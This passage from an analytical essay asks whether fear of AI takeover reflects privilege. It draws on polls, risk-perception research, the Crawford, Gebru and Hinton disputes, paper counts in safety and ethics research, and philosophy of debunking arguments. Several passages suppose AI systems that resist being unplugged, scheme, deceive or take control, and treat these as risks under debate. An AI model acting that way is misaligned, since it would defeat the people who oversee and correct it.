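| $100,000 or more | 40% | 15% |

All five groups worry more about bias than about extinction, and the difference is greatest among white respondents and wealthy respondents, which is the reverse of the prediction. The question on bias had only 103 Black and 107 Hispanic respondents, so the exact figures are unreliable. Respondents may also have understood "societal biases" in different ways. A conservative, for example, might think of software biased against conservatives. Still, nothing in these results suggests that privileged Americans worry about extinction because bias doesn't bother them. Crawford was writing about prominent technologists, and the pattern may be different among them.

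*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) examined women's concern about the harms of AI in more detail, using two rounds of a British government survey from 2023 and 2024 with a total of 9,172 participants. It found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment, and it exceeded 45 percentage points among younger, digitally skilled people who were highly concerned.

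Stephany and Duszynski then trained separate statistical models to predict which men and which women used AI tools. A combined measure of how risky people thought AI was for society was more useful for predicting women's use than men's. Stephany and Duszynski suggest that women who avoid AI may be responding sensibly to unsolved problems, and object to treating their caution as a lack of skill or confidence.

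The harms include lost privacy and lost jobs but not takeover, so the study can't show whether women fear takeover more or less than men do. Men's greater use of AI also makes the two groups harder to compare. YouGov found in 2025 that people who used AI tools at least weekly were far more positive about AI's effect on society than other people were. If using AI makes people less worried, men's greater use would hide some of the fear that McCorduck attributes to them. It is equally possible that people who are already relaxed about AI use it more.

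### The white male effect

Older research on how people judge risks makes the American results look less odd. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz compared how Americans rated a range of environmental health hazards. On average, white men rated them as less risky than white women and people of colour did. Risk researchers call this the white male effect. It came mainly from about 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings. Compared with everyone else, these men had more education and higher incomes, were more conservative, and put more trust in institutions and experts.

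One obvious explanation is that such men have more power. Someone who owns or manages a chemical plant, or knows people who do, gets more of its benefits and feels more in control of it than someone who lives next door. In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the effect depended on people's values and was strongest among white men who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. Their explanation was that people play down a danger when taking it seriously would mean restricting an activity that gives people like them their status, such as business or owning a gun.

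Applied to AI, this predicts that a man whose standing comes from building or investing in technology will dismiss a danger that might lead governments to restrict it, which is roughly the opposite of what McCorduck expects. McCorduck could reply that AI is a special case because, unlike a chemical plant, a machine cleverer than its owner might threaten his position at the top. The disagreement is then over whether such men first notice the threat from the machine or the threat from regulation, and asking them should show which.

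YouGov does not publish separate figures for white men, but its totals limit what those figures could be. If only white men differ and everyone else is equally concerned about extinction, then the women's figure of 46% applies to everyone else. If half of the white respondents are men, the white total of 43% puts white men at 40%. If two-thirds of the men are white, the men's total of 45% puts white men between 44% and 45%. By both estimates, white men are slightly less worried than other people, by an amount well within the margin of error. A large difference in either direction would be consistent with these totals only if differences among other groups offset it.

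The white male effect looks weak at best for AI and extinction. But if the privilege account were right, white men would be more worried than other people, and there is no sign of that among the general public.

### Threat, autonomy and hierarchy

A group's average level of fear does not show what causes it. A man might worry because he expects to lose his position, while a woman might be equally worried because she has read about instrumental convergence. Experiments can give better evidence about causes because researchers control what participants see.

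Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, examined whether people feel more threatened by robots they believe are autonomous. They drew on the work of psychologists who study prejudice between human groups and distinguish "realistic" threats, such as those to a group's safety and resources, from threats to its identity. They concluded that autonomous robots pose both kinds of threat and also threaten people's sense that humans are unique.

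This supports part of the critics' case. People seem to react to autonomous robots somewhat as they react to a rival group of people, and they care about being special as well as being safe. But the result need not have anything to do with privilege. A sensible person would be alarmed by a lorry with no driver, just as a slave owner would be alarmed by a servant who could act independently.

An experiment supports the critics only if autonomy frightens some groups more than others. In a hypothetical experiment, equal numbers of bosses and cleaners rate how threatened they feel on a scale from 1 to 7, and everyone gives a remote-controlled robot a 3. If an autonomous robot raises the rating to 5 in both groups, the experiment has found a human reaction to machines that people can't control. If it raises the rating to 6 among the bosses but only 4 among the cleaners, the average is still 5,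 but the bosses' position now seems to matter.

The characteristic most relevant to projection is an attitude rather than a job or skin colour. Psychologists use a questionnaire to measure "social dominance orientation", the degree to which someone thinks some groups should be above others. If people who fear AI are projecting their own wish to dominate onto the machine, those with high scores should be the most likely to expect it to take over. Kahan's theory suggests instead that many of them will dismiss the danger. The published results of YouGov's two 2026 surveys don't include such a questionnaire.

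Politics is a rough substitute for a measure of the wish to dominate, on which conservatives score higher than liberals on average. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would wipe people out. The liberal figure has since risen to 61%, while the conservative figure is 44%. In the Public First poll, 72% of those who voted for the left in 2024 and 61% of those who voted for the right saw at least a moderate risk. If the wish to dominate were the main source of the fear, conservatives ought to be more worried than liberals.

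There is reason not to rely on this too heavily, since liberals' attitudes to hierarchy can't have changed enough in three years to explain a rise of 19 points. More likely, they were following the news, or politicians such as Sanders, who proposed a ban on superintelligence while Trump rejected the idea. A researcher would do better to give people the questionnaire itself, and to ask separately whether they expect AI to take over and whether they would mind. Someone who thinks the strong always rule the weak might expect a takeover without being especially upset.

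The researcher would also have to measure general anxiety, given what McClure found, and make sure that everyone had read the same explanation of the danger. Even a clear link between dominance scores and fear would not show whether people were afraid of losing privilege. A poor man can believe in hierarchy as firmly as a rich one, and his fear of machines would then reflect how he thinks the world works.

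## Who issues the warnings, and whose harms get studied

White, male or wealthy Americans don't seem to fear extinction from AI more than other Americans do. But most of the critics were describing a much smaller group, the people whose warnings reach newspapers, conferences and governments. These critics also object to what those people leave out.

### Crawford's argument

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave the best-known version of this complaint in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times opinion article of June 2016. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom about machines smarter than people had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this a distraction from software that already discriminated. Programs trained on photographs of mostly white people had more trouble recognising other faces. COMPAS, a program for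 predicting reoffending, was twice as likely to wrongly mark defendants as high risk if they were Black, and twice as likely to wrongly mark them as low risk if they were white.

In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here".

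Suppose everyone rates the danger of a takeover at 4 out of 10, while people whom biased software could harm rate the danger from that software at 8 and everyone else rates it at 2. Everyone then fears a takeover equally, but it is the top worry only for people the software can't harm. Crawford could therefore be right even if polls find no extra fear of extinction among the privileged. YouGov's respondents didn't rank their worries this way, but she was writing about famous men. She offers no evidence about those men's motives and qualifies her claim with "perhaps".

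### The dispute of 2023

The argument returned in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, whose authors were among the letter's sharpest critics. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, as objecting that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

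DAIR (2023), the research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a reply by Gebru, Mitchell and two of their co-authors. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output, and refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals".

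"None" is a little too strong. DAME's *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI*, an essay that sides with the critics, quotes the letter's questions about whether people should let machines spread propaganda or automate away all the jobs. But the letter presented these as future decisions, while Gebru and her co-authors described people whom companies had already harmed.

The dispute became more personal in May, when Hinton left Google. Gebru had co-led the company's Ethical AI group until 2020. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Google told her to take its employees' names off the paper about language models, she set conditions, and she lost her job within days. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that Hinton could have spoken out then, when he had power at the company, and called it "a privilege"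 that he could now skip over discrimination and hate speech. Hinton told CNN that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, left Google in 2019 after organising employees against a military contract. In her reply, published in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She imagined him adding that he had millions of dollars, and that a superintelligence would mean "men like me would not be the most powerful entities in the world". Her interpretation combines Crawford's explanation with McCorduck's, but it is a guess at another person's thoughts. Hinton did not respond when the magazine asked him to comment.

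He did answer Rolling Stone, saying that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still thought bias was a less serious threat to humanity than being replaced by a more intelligent machine, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Silva and Oduro (2026) quote his answer in *Whose Safety?*, a critical study of AI safety research, but leave out this last part, which makes him sound more dismissive than he was.

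Someone who expects an AI takeover to kill everybody, including people who now face discrimination, can consider it the worse danger without caring less about the victims of bias. But how much effort each problem deserves also depends on how likely the danger is and how much the effort would help. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". That is true of every other issue, including cancer, which nobody thinks we should stop treating for that reason.

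Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about probability. People who think AI will probably get out of control see other work as futile, while those who think the chance is negligible see the warnings as a waste of resources. Whittaker gave two reasons for her own low estimate. She saw no evidence that language models were conscious, and she thought people could still unplug the servers. The first reason doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't require consciousness. The second is a real objection when people can reach the machine and it can't stop them.

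Whittaker's other complaint doesn't depend on any of this. She said that women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns, and that people took notice only when they heard it "from the father". Gebru lost her job, while Hinton appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*. Sex and race may well have contributed to the difference, but so may Hinton's fame as a pioneer of the technology and his prediction of a much larger disaster. It would be better to compare Hinton with a woman of similar standing who gave the same warning.

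### From worried people to public voices

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Musk bought the company, told Rolling Stone that "Doomer or existentialist people" are wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they worry about AI setting off a nuclear weapon instead. She gives no figures. Bristow and colleagues report the same charge, that the AI safety community consists mainly of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, but they present it as part of a stereotype they want people to examine.

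The people reporters named fit the description. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goudarzi (2023), reporting on it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, named Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Rolling Stone also named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But reporters picked these four because they were famous, and three of them ran AI companies, so the names mainly show who runs AI companies. A count of all the signatories by sex and race would be more informative, especially alongside the same count for AI researchers who didn't sign.

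Gebru's memories suggest why that second count matters. She told Rolling Stone that she would see four or five Black people at academic AI conferences of 5,000 to 7,000. If the figure were 5 in 6,000, a random list of 350 attendees would include an average of 350 × 5/6,000, or about 0.3, Black people, and only about one such list in four would include any. A statement on any subject would therefore have had almost no Black signatories if they had been drawn from those conferences. Her figures are rough, and many of the 2023 signatories were not AI researchers. Still, a nearly all-white list may reflect who gets into the field more than who in it is afraid.

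The DAME essay mocks white men who shout that the machine is alive, "whether they're hollering out of terror or excitement". Since the terrified and the excited are both white men, being white and male can't explain why only the first group is afraid. The same problem arises with the men in Horváthová's newspaper articles.

A group of public voices can also look quite unlike the people who share their fear. The following numbers are invented.

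| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worried about a takeover | 300 | 400 |
| Share of the worried who take it up professionally | 3% | 1% |
| Professional voices | 9 | 4 |

Women make up 57% of the worried people here (400 of 700), but men make up 69% of the people issuing warnings (9 of 13). If journalists quote each man twice as often as each woman, men supply 18 of every 22 quotations, or 82%. Someone who knew the subject only from newspapers would wrongly conclude that mostly men have this fear.

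The example doesn't refute Crawford, who wrote about the loudest voices, not everyone who worries. The question becomes why 3% of the worried men but 1% of the worried women take up the subject. Her answer might be that men with money and secure careers are freer to work on a remote danger. Another answer is that the work mostly requires training in computer science, which more men have. Comparing it with other jobs that need the same training would help distinguish between these explanations. If men are also three times as likely as women to write database software, the fear of losing privilege isn't needed to explain the difference.

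### What the community reads

People who work on AI safety may share a way of thinking as well as a sex or a skin colour. Silva and Oduro summarise a 2023 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who call the field an "epistemic community", a group with common ways of deciding what is true. On their account, its members are committed to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, share a set of methods, and get money from overlapping sources. The community grew up mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary and standard texts. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

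This affects how much weight the members' agreement deserves. Agreement among a hundred people who reached the same conclusion separately is much better evidence than agreement among a hundred who learned it from the same few books, particularly if some of the second group need the same funders' approval. The problem would remain if half the group were women from Lagos and Lima but everyone had read the same books. A more varied group might, however, include people who had once depended on a welfare office's computer and would ask questions that aren't in the books.

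Another explanation that competes with privilege is that people who fear an AI uprising have read the same things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the main ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Its author thinks this lack of knowledge significantly influences how experts assess the risk.

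The influence could run the other way, since people who are already frightened have much more reason to read about the subject than people who find it silly. The ideas could also persuade people without being true. Whichever is right, a critic who attributes the fear to privilege has to explain why machine learning experts, who are mostly well paid and well educated, disagree so much with one another.

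### Whether one worry drives out another

The priority claim needs different evidence. Crawford and Whittaker both used the word "distraction" or something close to it. In its simplest form, the idea is that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), warnings about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

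People don't seem to have a fixed amount of concern to divide among dangers. Someone who learns that their house is at risk of flooding doesn't stop worrying about burglars. But front-page space and parliamentary time are limited, so institutions may have to drop one subject to take up another, even if people's concerns haven't changed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

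Whittaker had something like this in mind when she objected to arguments about existential risk. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said they imply that everyone should wait until the most privileged people are under threat before treating a risk as big enough to matter. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show whether legislators and grant-makers reason this way.

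### Two sets of co-authors

The warnings might draw research effort away from other problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by adding up the keywords across each author's papers.

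Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also measured how many co-authorship links separate one author from another. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

Some of this separation follows from the definitions. When a safety specialist and an ethicist write a paper together, it goes into both their records, so at least one of them becomes a mixed author. A chain between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore always needs at least two steps, which would not be true if the labels were random. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% were mixed, which makes the field look less divided than the headline figure does. However, a single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed.

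Roytburg and Miller also stress that the 1% of authors with the most connections lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence on a few well-connected people would exist however the labels were assigned.

The two communities are probably fairly separate, but this does not mean that one diverts resources from the other. Researchers who never meet may have different funders, in which case neither group takes much from the other. Roytburg and Miller deliberately leave the question of diversion undecided.

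### Race in safety research

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro looked at what the papers were about. They started from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. They reasoned that if AI safety does the same, it will treat dangers to him as catastrophes and dangers to Black people as mere bias. Unlike most of the critics, they derived three predictions from the theory and said in advance what would contradict each one.

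They then had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, using only titles and abstracts. They defined "safety" as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" as work on harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The percentages for the last two rows and for ethics are calculated from their counts.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
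|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |
| Papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities | 7 (0.10%) | 24 (0.12%) |

Silva and Oduro emphasise that safety research overtook ethics research. But research on ethics and race also grew, both in number and as a share of all papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety was replacing it. The critics can reply that it might have grown faster if safety research hadn't expanded. Silva and Oduro also say that ethics fell to 4.2% at the general machine learning and language conferences, where safety reached 6.4%, so safety may have crowded out some ethics research at those conferences.

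They found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them just as an attribute of a dataset, and that none names Black communities. How surprising this is depends on how the papers were sorted. The model had to put each paper in exactly one class, and its instructions were to class papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem. If 20 of 100 papers on harmful chatbot output were mainly about racist output, and the rule moved those 20 to ethics, a count of the remaining 80 would find almost nothing about race.

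Silva and Oduro admit that "race research is classified as ethics" is partly true by construction, so they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the class label. Some avoid this problem better than others.

The number of safety papers that mention race at all still depends on the label, because the label decides which papers count as safety. The wording of the abstracts is a better measure. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety. But the model that judged the wording had already received each paper's classification, and "bias" and "fairness" are the ordinary words for discrimination. The place of publication is the most independent of the three measures. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those that focus on race. The subject is concentrated in a few places, although specialist conferences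 exist partly to concentrate a subject.

The definitions also affect the finding that 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harm to people. They also told the model that catastrophic risk alone didn't count as such harm, so it could classify an abstract about preventing human extinction as not mentioning harm to people.

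These objections weaken two of their results less. One category of safety paper, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, so its definition did not exclude papers about race. Yet the model classified none of the 91 papers in this category as having race as a central or substantial topic.

The other result is that safety measures can themselves cause harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case the training meant to align a model, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. According to Rolling Stone, companies cleaning their training data removed words such as "twink", which gay people had reclaimed from its insulting use, along with white supremacist slogans. People who design filters need to know this, but the studies of African American English were published as ethics research, which a safety engineer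 may never read.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake", not on how severe it is. Their data can't establish this. Safety abstracts mostly describe what a model does, such as producing harmful output or resisting an attack, and rarely mention any people. To show that the abstracts omit Black people in particular, Silva and Oduro would need to know how often the same abstracts name children, women or pensioners. If they hardly ever do, the abstracts still omit Black people, but as part of a wider tendency to leave people out.

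One such cause may be the way machine learning researchers work. About 94% of the safety papers used automated measurements, and about 1% studied people. A researcher can test a model overnight, but finding out how a welfare system treats its applicants takes months and needs the cooperation of an office that may not want to give it. Roytburg and Miller also mention engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model. These practical difficulties help explain why one kind of work does well at technical conferences, even if nobody was trying to protect white people. Critics could fairly say that a field which studies only what is easy to measure will still neglect many people's troubles.

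Most of the safety papers were about how models work inside, how to provoke them into misbehaving, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 were about controlling systems that might resist, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Adding work on supervising very capable systems (113 papers) and on the theory of agents (37) brings the total to 178, fewer than the 254 papers that focus on race. The comparison is rough, because people who study how models work often do so with a takeover in mind, and because the sample excluded company reports and unreviewed papers. But it suggests that safety research at these conferences has grown mostly through work on making chatbots behave, rather than work on preventing a takeover.

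The counts also depend on whose definition of safety is used. Silva and Oduro compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller's earlier study. Of the 1,882 papers in the comparison that the earlier study had called safety, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% in its safety class and most of the others in reliability or general machine learning. Using the broader definition, Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of pure safety papers (2,874) and pure ethics papers (2,959) over the whole period.

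### Company rules and research money

Companies' rules support the priority claim better than the conference papers do. The leading developers publish frameworks listing the model abilities that would require them to add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so a company could find that its model served Black users badly in housing or employment and its framework would not require it to act. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

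This shows what companies have promised to act on, but not that existential warnings led them to leave discrimination out of their frameworks. A company may deal with discrimination under other policies, and many countries prohibit it by law whatever the company's framework says. To show that the warnings were the cause, a critic would need an earlier draft or an internal discussion in which somebody removed discrimination to make room for loss of control.

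The priority claim could be most directly true of money, but this is also where the critics have offered the least evidence. Crawford's figure of "millions of dollars" covers only one side. Bristow and colleagues report further complaints that the safety side has been better at recruiting university students and at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. The recruitment complaint may be the more serious, because a student who spends ten years on one problem can't spend them on the other.

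A grant's effect on other causes is harder to trace. Suppose a foundation gives £10 million to AI safety, but without the warnings would have given £1 million to research on discriminatory software and £9 million to malaria. The warnings have then cost the research on discrimination £1 million, but most of the loss has fallen on people with malaria.

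## Whether explaining a fear answers it

A warning can be correct even if it takes money from other causes. The debunking claim, that the fear's social origin is a reason to give it less credence, challenges the warning more directly. Critics usually assert this without explaining why it follows. *Lemoine Syndrome*, a short blog post, argues that people who expect AI to resist being unplugged are projecting the tendencies of evolved creatures onto it, and recommends that anyone who is afraid "just look in a mirror". But the post also says that AI merely follows its users' orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok". That concedes a good deal to Omohundro and Bostrom, who warned about roughly this kind of machine, one that runs amok without feeling anything.

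### From the origin of a belief to its truth

A more careful critic could borrow a form of argument from ethics. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets it out with two premises. One says what caused a person's belief, and the other says that this cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth about the matter. Applied to AI, the argument would be:

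1. Privileged people believe that AI may take over because they project their own conduct onto it or dread losing their position.
2. Projection and the dread of losing one's position do not track the truth about what AI will do.
3. Therefore, privileged people's belief that AI may take over is unjustified.

The conclusion is only about the believers, not about machines. Kahane stresses that an argument of this kind can't show that a belief is false. If someone guesses the capital of Australia by tossing a coin, their belief is unjustified even if they get it right.

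Critics who infer from the origins of this fear that AI won't take over commit the genetic fallacy, which is to judge whether a belief is true by where it came from. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2019) discusses the ancient Greek thinker Xenophanes, who said that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. She observes that this seems to undermine Greek religion, although it is consistent with the existence of gods who look human. Similarly, even if ambitious men imagine an ambitious machine only because they are ambitious, the machine could still turn out to be ambitious.

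*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) opens with a standard modern example of the genetic fallacy. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. None of this counts against smoking bans today because, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains, overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have discovered the harm even if the Nazi party had never existed.

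The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the fallacy in 1934. In a 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach warned against confusing how someone arrived at a theory with whether the theory is justified. He wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. According to Srinivasan, Reichenbach seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. Critics who object to the influence of rich white men are in a very different position from a government that persecutes a minority, but under Reichenbach's distinction no theory should be judged by its author's race.

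### Lewis and the bank balance

C. S. Lewis gave the mistake a more mocking name, "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis complains that people assume without discussion that a man is wrong and then explain how he became so silly. As a small boy, Bulver hears his father make a correct claim about triangles, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man.

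Lewis compares the right procedure to checking a bank balance. If a man goes through his accounts and says he is rich, studying his character won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Anyone checking the claim has to do the sum themselves, and if his answer is wrong, they can then ask what misled him. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's complaint that the Bulverist credits himself with reasons and his opponent only with causes.

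Pinker largely passes Lewis's test, because people can judge his claims about testing machines and balancing goals without having any view about alpha males. Ali fails it, because he wants people to judge the plausibility of apocalyptic AI in political rather than scientific terms.

Nobody can quickly calculate the risk of an AI takeover, because that would require knowing what companies will build, how they will train it and how well people will respond when something goes wrong. Most people therefore have to rely on experts, and the experts disagree. People who can't check the experts' claims themselves have good reason to ask whether the experts are honest.

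### When the origin does matter

*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a psychology paper, uses an example to illustrate when a belief's origin undermines it. A person believes sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that they have caught a virus that makes people believe this. The virus would have given them the belief whether or not it was true, so they should give up the belief unless they have other evidence for it.

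For privilege to work like the virus, it has to explain the whole belief. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have studied physics if he had been a better musician. His lack of musical talent is then part of the explanation for his belief in relativity, but it doesn't undermine the belief, because the evidence also helps explain it. Kahane's other example is the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease first gave Marx the idea, he could later have found good reasons for it and kept believing it for those reasons.

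The same could be true of a researcher who became interested in AI after a frightening film. A critic would have to show that the film, or the researcher's social position, still sustains the belief. This is possible, because people do invent reasons for what they already want to believe. Kahane calls this rationalisation and distinguishes it from later finding real support for a belief.

Kahane also argues that the origins of a belief matter most when people can't give reasons for it, as when someone simply feels that one outcome is worse than another. The argument from instrumental convergence does give reasons, and people can examine each step. But when an expert puts the chance of a takeover at 5% or 50%, the number usually depends partly on judgement that the expert can't fully explain. A social explanation therefore has more force against such an estimate than against the argument.

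How much explaining a fear weakens the case for it depends on how the experts would have reacted if there were no danger. Suppose you put the chance of a takeover at 10% and then hear that a group of experts is worried. You think there is a 90% chance that they would be worried if the danger were real and a 30% chance if it were not. Their worry should raise your estimate to 25%, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and 0.09 is a quarter of the sum. Then you discover that these experts are so anxious about their own status that they had a 90% chance of being worried whether or not the danger was real. Their worry is no longer evidence of danger, so your estimate returns to 10%. It doesn't fall any lower, because learning that their worry is unreliable isn't evidence against the danger.

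### Evidence that someone is biased

The possibility of bias is not enough to undermine a belief, since anyone might be biased about anything. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) imagines an experiment in which people read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients and find it convincing. The experimenter then tells them that hidden cues had made half of them misread it. The participants should now be less confident, and they can't restore their confidence by arguing that pets do help, so they must have been in the other half. The experimenter might also have been exposed to hidden cues at some time, but she has no particular reason to think so and can remain as confident as before.

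Vavova holds that people should revise a belief when they have good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. A wealthy man who fears an AI takeover would be in the participants' position if research had shown that being wealthy or male biases people toward that fear. There is no sign of this in the available surveys, so for now his position is closer to the experimenter's.

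His education may be a bigger problem than his wealth. Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had accepted it, but he didn't think Oxford was the better school. Vavova concludes that Cohen plausibly had reason to doubt himself.

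A student who joins an AI safety group today may be in much the same situation, because she might have learned to see takeover as a distraction if she had joined an AI ethics institute. If she considers the two equally good at finding the truth, she can't just assume she picked the right one. The student at the ethics institute has the same problem.

Accusing somebody else of bias takes evidence too. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, warns against reasoning that my view is correct and my opponent is clever and well informed, so only bias can explain why he disagrees. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss any opponent. Ballantyne then considers a better method, using the example of a father who thinks his son played best in a music contest. The grounds for calling him biased are that fathers tend to be biased about their sons and that nothing is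 known to correct for the bias in his case. The accusation would be much weaker if he were a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism.

To use Ballantyne's method, critics must first show that privilege tends to make people overestimate the danger of AI. Research on other hazards has found the opposite tendency, known as the white male effect, in which white men rate risks lower than other people do. Until someone shows that AI is different, the method gives critics more reason to suspect a wealthy sceptic than a wealthy alarmist.

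### What a narrow group may overlook

Critics have a stronger argument, based on standpoint theory, that doesn't accuse anyone of projection. Standpoint theory holds that social position affects what a person can easily know, and that marginalised people can have an advantage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* names Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins among the scholars who developed it. They proposed that researchers should start from women's experience, particularly of caring work.

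Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, report the common objections that the theory assumes all members of an oppressed group share some essential nature and that it treats them as automatically right. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, rejects both assumptions and doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held them. She also distinguishes having a certain place in society from having a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about how their place affects what they know.

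Her main example is the heroine of Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche is a Black domestic worker who takes a temporary job with a rich white family in North Carolina whose secrets include a murder. The family talks in front of her as if she weren't there. She learns more from the messes she cleans up and the errands she runs, and checks her guesses with an older woman who knows what other servants have seen. She has become good at judging her employers because her living depends on it, and she has no wish to protect the family's opinion of itself. She is therefore better placed to solve the crime than the people with more power and schooling.

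AI researchers could be missing things in the same way as Blanche's employers. If they know servants mainly from films, they may picture failure as a robot revolt and overlook a welfare program that wrongly stops people's payments. They may also mistake a loss of their own for a loss to humanity. Suppose software takes over all the important decisions at a warehouse company and nobody there can overrule it. The directors would feel an unprecedented loss of control, but the workers, whose shifts and targets someone else already set, might notice little change. Someone who says that humanity is about to lose control of its future should explain which people have that control now.

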